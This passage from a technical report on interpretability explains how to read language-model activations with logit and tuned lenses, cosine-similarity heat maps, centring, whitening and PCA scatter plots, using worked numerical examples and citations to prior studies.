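$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\right)$$

If every activation in a late-layer cluster decodes to "Yes", the activations probably cluster because they share that answer. If they decode to different tokens, the cluster needs another explanation.

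The logit lens works best in the last layers, which is where the question arises. In the eight models Lombardo and colleagues studied, its top token matched the model's final token about 1 per cent of the time in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3 to 10 per cent in the long middle stretch, and 30 to 50 per cent in the last fifth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributes this partly to drift, in which a layer may represent a feature differently from the final layer, whose format the readout is designed for. A meaningless result from a middle layer is therefore not evidence that the activation contains no prediction.

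The tuned lens corrects for drift by learning a linear map and an offset for each layer that bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. Using tuned lenses, Lombardo and colleagues found that the token the model finally predicts already ranked first at layer 1 in a fifth to a third of cases. Many of these early matches may be guesses. Gupta and colleagues, also using tuned lenses, found that in Pythia-6.9B over 75 per cent of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33 per cent at the last layer. Later layers changed about 80 per cent of those early guesses.

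Training a lens to match the final output also has a drawback. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the remaining layers with a linear estimate of how a small change in the activation would affect the output. Barez and colleagues report that it is most informative at intermediate depths, about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

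A simpler check for the shared-answer question is to recolour the scatter plot by the model's predicted next token for each prompt. This needs no lens, because the forward pass that produced the activations also produced those predictions. Variants such as "Yes" and "yes" should get the same colour. If topic and answer coincide in the set, colouring by topic and colouring by answer will match the clusters equally well. Separating the two explanations then requires new prompts, such as questions about capitals and spiders that include both answers for each topic.

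### How far the two phases generalise

Haim and McNamee intervened on three models of similar size, all from 2024, using tasks whose answer is a single item from a short closed list. They did not study problems where the model works through several steps before answering. Other researchers also find a change with depth, but they place it at different depths.

| Study | Models | Evidence | Where the change falls |
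|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and McNamee | Three, 7–8B | Interventions on input and last tokens | About two thirds of the way through |
| Csordás and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B | Size of updates, skipped layers, logit lens | Near the middle |
| Gupta and colleagues | Four, up to 8B | Tuned lens, replaced activations | Within the first half, on fixed-option tasks |
| Doimo and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | Clusters and dimensionality | Near the middle (around layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3 8B) |
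| Lombardo and colleagues | Eight, 1–32B | Geometry of trained lenses | Two changes, at about 20 and 79 per cent |

The estimates differ partly because each group defines the change differently. Gupta and colleagues mark the point where the permitted answers (A to D, or "positive" and "negative") fill the top ranks. The model then chooses among them in the remaining layers. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half of the model affected the current prediction but barely affected predictions for later tokens, which is consistent with those layers being devoted to predicting the next token. They ran most of their tests on only ten maths problems. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages, the last two of which form the prediction and then sharpen it.

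A boundary given as a fraction of depth may not carry over to a larger model. Across Lombardo and colleagues' models, the middle phase grew with depth while the final phase took up a nearly constant number of layers, so the final phase would be a smaller share of a deeper network. Layer 16 of a 32-layer model is a common choice for a single plot. It falls before the boundary on Haim and McNamee's measure, close to it on Csordás and colleagues' measure, and well inside the middle phase on Lombardo and colleagues' measure.

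## Cosine similarity between activations

The cosine similarity of two activations is their dot product divided by the product of their norms:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two activations equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A heat map of all the pairwise similarities shows the entries of $\hat H\hat H^\top$, where the rows of $\hat H$ are the *n* activations, each divided by its norm. Most people sort the prompts by label first, so that any similarity within a label appears as a square block on the diagonal.

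### Eight activations with a shared offset

Suppose eight prompts give the activations (10, ±3, ±1, ±0.5), one for each combination of signs. Each has a norm of 10.5, because its squared entries sum to 110.25. In the dot product of any two, the first entries contribute 100, and each other pair of entries adds its squared size if the signs match and subtracts it if they differ. Two activations that differ in all three signs therefore have a cosine of 89.75/110.25, or about 0.81, and all 28 pairs fall between 0.81 and 1. A heat map of these cosines would look almost uniform on a colour scale from −1 to 1.

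Centring subtracts the average activation, here (10, 0, 0, 0), and leaves (0, ±3, ±1, ±0.5). The cosines then range from −1 to 1. The last column of the table gives the cosines after standardising, one of the remedies compared below.

| Entries that differ in sign | Raw | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Third and fourth | 0.977 | 0.76 | −0.33 |
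| Second | 0.837 | −0.76 | 0.33 |
| Second and fourth | 0.832 | −0.80 | −0.33 |
| Second and third | 0.819 | −0.95 | −0.33 |
| All three | 0.814 | −1 | −1 |

The main contrast in this set is the sign of the second entry, which was hard to see in the raw cosines because of the shared 10. Here the raw cosine is 0.907 plus 0.093 times the centred cosine, so centring doesn't change the order of the pairs. A colour scale from 0.8 to 1 would have shown the same two blocks. This linear relationship holds because the eight activations have equal norms and differ only at right angles to the offset. In a real set, centring usually changes the order of the pairs too.

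### The baseline for unrelated prompts

Two random directions in *d* dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's *d* entries add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/*d*. At a width of 2,560 the standard deviation is 0.02, so a cosine of 0.1 would look like strong evidence of a relationship.

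Real activations are far above this baseline, because they all contain the same terms: the starting vector of the last token, whatever attention brings over from the template, and any constant the blocks add to every input. If the shared part is a vector *m*, and the remainders are unrelated vectors of norm *r* at right angles to it, two activations have a cosine of about

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+r^2}$$

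This is 0.5 when the shared part is as long as the remainder and 0.9 when it is three times as long.

Even after centring, the chance spread is wider than $1/\sqrt{d}$, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the *j*th direction, the set behaves as if it had only

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

dimensions, a number known as the participation ratio. The eight centred activations have variances of 9, 1 and 0.25, which gives 1.3 dimensions and a chance spread of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random directions in four dimensions. The useful baseline for a heat map is therefore an empirical one: the cosines between unrelated prompts in the same template, at the same layer of the same model.

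### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Activations tend to point in similar directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Since a 2019 paper by Kawin Ethayarajh, they have usually measured it as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributes to that average. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they averaged each term over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and divided it by the average cosine similarity to get that dimension's share.

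In the tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions, a handful of dimensions accounted for most of the average cosine similarity. The most extreme case was layer 11 of XLNet, where the average was 0.98 and a single dimension accounted for 99.6 per cent of it. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A value of 180 adds 32,400 to an activation's squared length, while 767 values of 0.77 would add only about 450.

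A dimension can raise every cosine without affecting which pairs look most alike, as the first entry does in the eight-vector example. To check whether the dimensions that contribute most do the same, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained 3 per cent of the variance in the originals after one dimension was removed. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82 per cent after one was removed and 23 per cent after three. So these dimensions also largely determined which tokens seemed similar.

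They then set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosines did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The values of these dimensions were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation. They may therefore be less of a problem in a heat map of last-token activations. If every prompt ends in the same token at about the same position, such a dimension may be nearly constant, and centring would then remove it.

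Newer measurements include larger models and other kinds of network:

- Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high average cosines in one or more layers of character-level language models, speech models and some of the vision transformers they tested. Rare words, an earlier explanation, can't account for that. A single untrained transformer block also gave outputs slightly more alike than its inputs.
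- Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentence pairs with similarity, paraphrase or inference labels. In nine of them, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the single most variable dimension held over 1 per cent of the variance. Other simple measures agreed with the labels better than cosine did in those nine, by 0.055 in rank correlation on average. In the other ten the difference was 0.001.
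- Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, drew a heat map of ten unrelated sentences from the recurrent state of Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer and has no attention. It was a solid block of one colour with an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave a varied heat map with an average of 0.45.

Cosines can still be informative when their average is high. On 1,500 benchmark sentence pairs, Wagh and Singh found an average cosine of 0.984 for RoBERTa's averaged activations. The cosines differed only slightly between pairs, but ranking the pairs by those small differences gave fair agreement with the benchmark's similarity scores (a rank correlation of 0.65).

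### Centring, standardising and whitening

Godey and colleagues cite a 2021 result that subtracting the average activation (centring) removes almost all anisotropy from language models' representations. Centring is appropriate if whatever all the prompts share is irrelevant to the question, which is a reasonable assumption for a shared template and a shared last token. Centring also makes every value in the heat map depend on which other prompts are in the set.

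The activations (10, 3, 1, 0.5) and (10, 3, −1, 0.5) have a raw cosine of 0.98, whatever else is in the set. Centred with all eight activations, they have a cosine of 0.80. If the researcher drops the four activations whose second coordinate is −3, the average becomes (10, 3, 0, 0) and the cosine of the same pair falls to −0.6. The two prompts haven't changed, but centring now removes the property they share, the 3 in the second coordinate, because every remaining prompt has it.

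Centring also guarantees that some cosines will be negative. If *n* activations have equal norm after centring, the average cosine between different prompts is −1/(*n* − 1), and with two prompts it is always −1. A negative centred cosine means only that the two prompts' activations lie on different sides of the set's average, and is not evidence that the model represents the prompts as opposites.

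If the groups differ in size, subtracting the overall average makes the smaller group look more tightly clustered, even when both are equally scattered. Suppose 40 true statements and 10 false ones differ along one direction, with the group centres at +1 and −1, and every activation also has unrelated variation of norm 1. The average is at 0.6, so after centring the true group is 0.4 from the origin and the false group is 1.6 from it. The typical cosine within a group is then 0.14 for the true statements (0.16/1.16) and 0.72 for the false ones (2.56/3.56). With equal groups, both would be 0.5. A heat map would therefore show a clear block of false statements and almost no block of true ones. To avoid this, one can balance the groups or subtract the average of a large, fixed reference set. Using a fixed reference set also makes heat maps of different sets comparable.

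Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity and removed the apparent decline in quality towards the last layers. Standardising treats every coordinate as equally important. In the eight-vector example, the first coordinate never varies and must be dropped, and the other three become ±1. A difference in the fourth entry, originally 0.5, then lowers the cosine as much as a difference in the second, originally 3. This helps if the small entry carries meaning but hurts if it is noise. The result also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream with respect to the model's computation. Standardising works on dominant dimensions because they happen to lie along single axes.

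Whitening rescales activations along the directions in which the set varies, rather than along the coordinate axes. It replaces each centred activation $h$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so that every direction has the same variance. In the eight-vector example, this gives the same result as standardising because the coordinates are uncorrelated. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) compares heat maps of 2,000 embeddings before and after whitening, and the cosines fall in all seven models. Whitening is designed to have this effect, so the fall alone doesn't show that the new cosines are better.

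The drawback of whitening is that it magnifies directions in which activations barely vary. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measures this effect in image encoders. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the leading 95 of 768 directions account for about two thirds of an embedding's norm. Whitening gives every direction equal variance, which reduces their share to 95/768, or about 12 per cent.

Whitening doesn't work on small sets of prompts. When there are no more prompts than dimensions, whitening within the directions the set covers gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(*n* − 1). A heat map of 50 prompts at a width of 4,096 would therefore show about −0.02 for every pair. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.001 to every variance before inverting a covariance matrix estimated from 600 last-token activations. In a model wider than 600,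 though, some directions have no variance in the sample, so their adjusted variance is only 0.001 and they can receive the largest weights.

Another option is to change the measure and leave the activations alone. The rank-based measure in Parupudi's comparison replaces each entry by its rank within the vector, so a value of 180 counts only as the highest. It gained 0.053 over cosine in the nine affected models. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's performance and nearly eliminated that advantage. Fitting a separate weight for each dimension to the task helps only a little. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), a regression of this kind raised rank agreement on comparisons of measurements from 33.4 to 36.4 on average.

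Centring the activations is the sensible default for the routine in this report, with the raw heat map shown next to the centred one. PCA also centres the activations, so the centred heat map is the one to compare with the scatter plot.

### Which inner product?

Standardising and whitening both amount to replacing the dot product $x\cdot y$ with $x^\top G\,y$ for some matrix $G$. Ordinary cosine similarity uses the identity matrix for $G$, and critics have long objected that nothing about a trained model determines this choice.

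In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) use a simple recommender model to show that cosines can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The model learns a vector for each user and each item and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. If training penalises only the size of the predictions, stretching a dimension of the user vectors and shrinking the same dimension of the item vectors, as with the toy activation and its unembedding, gives an equally good solution but changes the cosines between items. In one version of the model, a permissible rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero. Their proof covers only linear models, and they attribute the problem to this freedom to rescale rather than to cosine similarity itself. When training penalises the two sets of vectors separately, as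 weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotation, but they leave open whether its cosines are the most meaningful.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied the argument to hidden layers by stretching the hidden vectors of two small image classifiers and adjusting the next layer to compensate. Predictions stayed the same, but cosines changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, about eight of each point's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that the argument also holds for a language model's residual stream when a linear unembedding reads it directly.

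Normalisation limits how far this objection applies to real transformers. Each block of a Llama-type model receives the residual stream after RMSNorm has divided it by a multiple of its Euclidean norm. Stretching one axis changes that norm by different factors for different activations, and no fixed adjustment of the weights can undo this. The model therefore uses Euclidean length in the raw stream, though that doesn't prove that Euclidean angles track meaning. After the final normalisation, axes can again be stretched without changing the model's output, because the learned weights $g_j$ can supply the stretch. Models that reuse the unembedding as their input embedding are more constrained. The objection therefore applies most directly to the last entry in Hugging Face's list of activations, which comes after the final normalisation.

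*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues, in reply to Steck and colleagues, that the fault lies in training. If a model has to keep its vectors at length 1 while it learns, its dimensions can't be rescaled without breaking that constraint. The proof fails for some special sets of vectors. For example, rescaling the eight activations to (3, ±10, ±1, ±0.5) keeps every norm at 10.5 but lowers the smallest cosine from 0.81 to −0.84. A large, varied set would exclude such coincidences, so the conclusion is sound in practice. But it applies only to models trained to produce comparable embeddings. Computing a cosine between language-model activations normalises them after ordinary training, which Bouhsine concedes doesn't help.

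Park and colleagues took a different route in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), and chose an inner product to suit the model. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates it, their causal inner product puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical number might. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the usual formula for two unembedding vectors, where $\Sigma_\gamma$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary:

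$$\langle \gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\gamma'$$

For final activations, the corresponding formula uses $\Sigma_\gamma$ itself, so that dot products between activations and unembedding rows keep their values. The resulting cosine equals the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the two prompts' token scores. In the three-token toy model, the activation (2, 2, 1) gives scores of 4, 3 and 1, and (2, 1, 2) gives 3, 4 and 2. The ordinary cosine between the activations is 0.89, and the correlation between their scores is 0.65. Multiplying the first axis by 10, and adjusting the unembedding to keep the scores the same, raises the ordinary cosine to 0.998 but leaves the correlation at 0.65.

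Lee and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with showing that three definitions of a linear representation agree under this inner product. The practical evidence is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a method for splitting the unembedding matrix into features produced meaningful ones only after whitening. In *Concepts Whisper* (2026), whitening did not improve a method for transferring concept directions from one language to another, across 17 models. The formula comes from the unembedding, so there is no obvious reason it should apply to a middle layer, where later blocks still have to process the activation.

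### Activations and difference vectors

Papers also report cosines between directions, where each direction is a difference between two average activations, such as the average for true statements about cities minus the average for false ones. These cosines can't be compared with cosines between activations, because subtraction cancels the shared offset. In the eight-vector example, (10, 3, 1, 0.5) − (10, −3, 1, 0.5) = (0, 6, 0, 0), and (10, 3, 1, 0.5) − (10, 3, −1, 0.5) = (0, 0, 2, 0). The cosine between these differences is 0, although every pair of the eight activations has a cosine of at least 0.81. A cosine of 0.8 may therefore be unusually high for two directions even if it is ordinary for two prompts' activations.

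Two difference vectors can be similar just because they share a term. If *a*, *b* and *c* are unrelated vectors of equal norm, *a* − *c* and *b* − *c* have a cosine of about 0.5, because both contain −*c*. Likewise, if a researcher subtracts activations on the same neutral prompts from activations on angry prompts and on sad ones, the resulting "anger" and "sadness" directions will have a positive cosine even if the angry and sad prompts have nothing in common. Using separate neutral prompts for each direction avoids most of this, provided the neutral prompts share no other property that distinguishes them from the emotional ones. Shuffling the emotional and neutral labels within each comparison and recomputing both differences many times gives a better chance baseline than $1/\sqrt{d}$.

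### How high the cosine could have been

A direction estimated from a limited number of prompts or responses contains noise, so two estimates of the same direction have a cosine below 1. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured this upper limit in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. For each of 31 languages, they computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B by taking the model's average activation when it answers as itself and subtracting its average when it plays a role. They averaged over response tokens instead of using last-token activations, but the same reasoning applies to both.

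The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two independent runs in English agreed at 0.969, and two in Swahili at 0.886. The noise in both axes limits a comparison between languages. If it is independent, the highest cosine to expect between two languages with the same true axis is the square root of the product of their repeat-run values:

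$$\sqrt{0.969\times 0.886}\approx 0.93$$

Dividing 0.378 by 0.93 gives 0.41, so noise accounts for very little of the gap between Swahili and English. The effect of noise is less clear for Spanish, because Yoo and colleagues report repeat runs only for English and Swahili. If Spanish were as noisy as Swahili, its ceiling would also be 0.93, only slightly above the measured 0.911.

A repeat run captures only what changes between runs, so it would miss a mistranslation that shifted both Swahili axes in the same way. Such an error could have occurred because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no person checked them. Languages that the tokeniser splits into more tokens per character had axes less like the English one, even after Yoo and colleagues accounted for each language's share of web pages. Part of the difference may therefore come from averaging over smaller pieces of words.

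Running the same prompts again gives the same last-token activations apart from small numerical differences, so the resulting similarity ceiling of about 1 is uninformative. A useful ceiling requires varying the prompts. For a heat map, one can reword each prompt and compute the cosine similarity between the activations for the two versions. For a difference vector, one can split the prompts into random halves, compute the direction from each half, and take the cosine *r* between them. Each half gives a noisier direction than the full set, so directions from two separate full-size sets of prompts would have a higher cosine, about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For example, if *r* is 0.80, the estimate for full-size sets is 0.89.

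## Projecting activations onto two principal components

A heat map shows how similar each pair of prompts is, while PCA gives each prompt a position. Pearson published the method in 1901, and Hotelling developed it further in 1933. The earliest PCA scatter plot that de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues identified in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) is from 1960 and shows measurements of 48 turtle shells.

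### The calculation

Let the *n* activations be the rows of a matrix with *d* columns, and subtract the average activation from every row to get the centred matrix *X*. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

$$X = USV^\top$$

The columns of *V* are unit vectors at right angles to one another in activation space. These are the principal components. *S* is a diagonal matrix of singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and *U* has one row per prompt. Multiplying both sides by *V* gives the scores:

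$$XV = US$$

The entry in row *i* and column *k* is the projection of prompt *i*'s centred activation onto component *k*. The scatter plot shows the first two columns. (Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, keep the term "principal component" for the columns of scores and call its use for the directions confusing, though Northeastern's course uses it that way.)

To see why these directions have the most variance, take any unit vector *v*. The variance of the projections onto it is $v^\top C v$, where $C = X^\top X/n$ is the covariance matrix. Maximising this while keeping the length of *v* at 1 leads to the condition

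$$Cv = \lambda v$$

So *v* must be an eigenvector of *C*, a direction that *C* scales without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 has the most variance of any direction at right angles to PC1, and each later component has the most variance of any direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The SVD gives the same components, and its singular values $s_k$ satisfy $\lambda_k = s_k^2/n$. The explained variance of component *k* is its share of the total variance, $\lambda_k/\sum_j \lambda_j$.

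The first two components span the plane with the smallest sum of squared distances to the centred activations. No other projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance.

In Python the whole procedure takes five lines:

```
X        = acts - acts.mean(axis=0)
U, S, Vt = numpy.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
scores   = U * S                    # one row per prompt
share    = S**2 / (S**2).sum()      # explained variance
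plot(scores[:, 0], scores[:, 1])
```

### The eight activations again

Centring turned the eight activations of the cosine example into (0, ±3, ±1, ±0.5). Their entries are uncorrelated, so the components lie along the coordinate axes:

| Component | Direction | Singular value | Variance | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 8.49 | 9 | 87.8% |
| PC2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2.83 | 1 | 9.8% |
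| PC3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.25 | 2.4% |

Software that divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n* gives variances of 10.29, 1.14 and 0.29, but the shares are the same. The shared value of 10, which pushed every raw cosine above 0.8, has no effect here, and a shared value of 1,000 would have none either.

The scatter plot has points at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), with two activations at each. If the label depends on the sign of the second entry, the two classes are on the left and right. If it depends on the third entry, they are at the top and bottom. If it depends on the fourth entry, both classes are at the same four points, and the plotting program would draw one class on top of the other, leaving four dots in a single colour.

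This plot keeps 97.6 per cent of the variance, well above the 70 per cent that Jolliffe and Cadima mention as a common, though subjective, cut-off. Yet the sign of the fourth entry classifies all eight activations correctly. Explained variance measures how much of the total spread a plot keeps, and a label may account for very little of that spread.

Plotting PC1 against PC3 would separate the classes. Nguyen and Holmes (2019), in *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction*, recommend looking at several pairs of components when the first two or three explain too little of the variance. They also warn that the strongest signal is sometimes a confound, with the variation of interest in later components. The ICLR Blogposts study routinely keeps six components in its plots of token position and draws all fifteen pairs.

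### Reading the axes and distances

The sign of each component is arbitrary because if *v* satisfies the eigenvector condition, so does −*v*. True statements may appear on the right at layer 15 and on the left at layer 16 only because the software returned the opposite sign. The origin is meaningful because it is the average of the set.

When two components have equal variance, their directions are arbitrary too. The lecture notes *6.1 Classical MDS* give an example with five points, one at the origin and four at distance 1 along the axes. Two mathematically equivalent calculations in the statistics program R returned different coordinates, one set rotated by about 12 degrees. The distances between the points were the same in both.

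If PC1 and PC2 explain equal variance, the plot may come out rotated, which does little harm. For example, if the third entry were ±3 instead of ±1, the eight activations could equally well form a square or a diamond in the plot. A label carried by the second entry would still divide them in two, but the dividing line might be diagonal. Separation along a slanted line is therefore no weaker than separation along an axis.

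A tie between PC2 and PC3 is more serious because it affects what the plot contains. If the fourth entry were ±1, the vertical axis could be the third entry, the fourth, or any mixture of the two, so the plot might separate the label carried by the fourth entry perfectly or not at all. Exact ties are rare in real activations, but when the two variances are close, replacing a few prompts can change the vertical axis in the same way. The third component's explained variance is therefore worth reporting along with that of the first two.

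Distances in the plot are never longer than the originals, provided the plot shows unscaled scores. The squared distance between two activations is a sum over all components, and the plot keeps two of its terms:

$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = \sum_k (z_{ik} - z_{jk})^2$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is the score of prompt *i* on component *k*. Two prompts are at least as far apart in activation space as they are in the plot, so prompts that look close may be far apart. In the example, (10, 3, 1, 0.5) and (10, 3, 1, −0.5) are 1 apart but land on the same point. An overlap between two colours is therefore weak evidence that the activations overlap. A gap between two colours means that the activations of the plotted prompts are also separated, although the gap may be unrelated to the label and may not recur with new prompts.

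Unequal axis scales can still distort what the reader sees. Most plotting software fills a square or rectangular frame by default, which stretches PC2. The eight activations cover 6 units horizontally and 2 vertically, so a square frame would make the difference in the third entry look as large as the one in the second. In Nguyen and Holmes's simulated example, a square frame made two clusters look like a different pair, one above the other. Their remedy is to give one unit the same length on both axes, which in Matplotlib takes the command `ax.set_aspect("equal")`. (They also describe this as matching the frame to the ratio of the variances. That would be 9 to 1 here, whereas equal units give 3 to 1, the ratio of the standard deviations.)

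It is harder to tell what an axis represents. Jolliffe and Cadima's example uses nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. Every measurement contributes to PC1 with the same sign, so PC1 measures overall size. PC2 contrasts length with height and width, so it describes shape. The entries of a component are less helpful with activations because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no agreed meaning. Instead, the reader has to compare the prompts at the two ends of the axis and guess what distinguishes them. There may be no single answer, because components must be at right angles even when the properties that produced the variation are not. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three very different datasets with identical components.

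Standardising the coordinates before PCA changes the result, and Nguyen and Holmes advise against it when all the measurements share a unit. For the eight activations, it would make all three variances equal. The points would become the corners of a cube, and the choice of principal components would be arbitrary. Standardising may still be justified when a few dimensions dominate, but then the plot no longer shows distances in the residual stream.

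### From the table of dot products to the plot

The scatter plot and the heat map look like separate pieces of evidence, but both come from the table of dot products between centred activations. Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix,

$$XX^\top = USV^\top VSU^\top = US^2U^\top$$

The eigenvectors of this *n* by *n* table are the columns of *U*, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the scores *US*, except that the sign of each column is arbitrary. One can therefore draw the scatter plot from the table without the activations.

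In the example, the table has 10.25 along its diagonal. The dot product of two different activations is ±9 ± 1 ± 0.25, where a term is negative if the activations differ in the corresponding entry. The nonzero eigenvalues of the table are 72, 8 and 2. The eigenvector for 72 has entries of ±1/√8, and multiplying these by √72 gives the PC1 scores, ±3.

*Some distance properties of latent root and vector methods* (Gower, 1966) showed that pairwise distances alone are also enough to compute the projection. Multiplying the squared distances by −½, then subtracting each row's and column's average and adding back the overall average, gives the same table of dot products between centered activations. This procedure is called classical multidimensional scaling, and with Euclidean distances it is equivalent to PCA. The table doesn't contain the directions *V*, which one would need for an intervention.

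The two-component plot also reproduces the dot products in the table as closely as any arrangement of points in a plane can, measured by the sum of squared differences, as *6.1 Classical MDS* explains. For the two activations that differ only in the fourth entry, the dot product is 9.75 in the table and 10 in the plot.

A heat map of centred cosines is this table with each entry divided by the norms of its two centred activations. The eight activations all have a centred norm of 3.2, so their heat map and table differ only by a constant factor. In real sets the norms vary, so the heat map and the PCA plot can disagree. The centred activations (0, 3, 1, 0) and (0, 6, 2, 0) have a cosine of 1 but are 3.2 apart in the plot. Two centred activations near the average, (0, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, −0.1, 0, 0), have a cosine of −1 but are very close together in the plot. To remove this difference, one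 can scale the centred activations to length 1 and run the SVD on them without centring again.

The heat map and the PCA plot can also differ because only the PCA plot is centred. A raw heat map corresponds to PCA without centring, which Jolliffe and Cadima note some fields call SVD. Without centring, the first component of the eight activations would be the shared offset. Every prompt would score 10 on it, and it would account for 91 per cent of the total squared length. The second component would be PC1 from the centred plot. The uncentred plot would have two dots, at (10, 3) and (10, −3), each representing four activations. The ICLR Blogposts study leaves out centring to preserve the position of the origin. For its plots of layers, it also scales every activation to length 1, so the components in those plots come from the table of raw cosines.

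When the plot and the heat map disagree, the main reason is usually that the heat map includes the components the plot discards. Suppose two centred activations have equal norms, each has 20 per cent of its squared norm in the plotted plane, and they land on the same point. Their cosine can be anything from −0.6 to 1, depending on the other 80 per cent. A quick check is to compute a second heat map from the plotted coordinates alone. If a block appears in the full centred heat map but not in this one, the similarity probably lies in the discarded components.

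### Which activations to fit

The components depend on which activations PCA is fitted to. Researchers usually fit PCA separately for each layer, as in Northeastern's pun exercise. This gives each layer the plane that captures the most variance in its activations, but it also means that PC1 at layer 5 and PC1 at layer 25 are different directions. A prompt can therefore appear in different corners of the two plots even if its position in activation space hasn't changed.

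A single fit to all layers puts every activation in the same coordinates, but it uses up components on the differences between layers. Suppose a later layer has the same eight activations, except that the first entry is 20 instead of 10. In the pooled set of sixteen, the first entry has a variance of 25 and becomes PC1. The second entry becomes PC2, and the third, which a separate fit would show, drops out of the plot. Growing norms make this worse. In the ICLR Blogposts study, the large activations of later layers tended to overpower all other variation unless activations were scaled to length 1. After scaling, the study's pooled plots show a clear progression from layer to layer, which is useful for studying depth but reveals little about any label.

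That study also fits PCA to all the activations but plots only averages over samples or positions, because the individual points would be too crowded to read. Averaging removes the spread within each group, so the groups look more distinct than they are. However, a UMAP plot of 500,000 individual vectors also shows attention outputs and MLP outputs in distinct regions, so the evidence for their separation doesn't come only from averaged points.

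Pooling datasets raises a similar problem. If half the statements are about cities and half about animals, PC1 may well separate the topics. Subtracting each dataset's own average before pooling removes the offset between topics, but it can also remove the difference between true and false statements. In the extreme case where every city statement is true and every animal statement is false, subtracting the averages leaves both classes with the same average activation. The proportion of true statements should therefore be the same in every dataset.

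A fit to one set can also supply the axes for another. One subtracts the first set's average $\mu_A$ from a new activation and projects the result onto the first set's components:

$$z = V_A^\top (h - \mu_A)$$

Projecting new activations onto components that were already fitted keeps the axes fixed. The ICLR Blogposts study recommends using this method to compare a model before and after a change. It also tests a pattern more fairly, because the plane was chosen without the new prompts.

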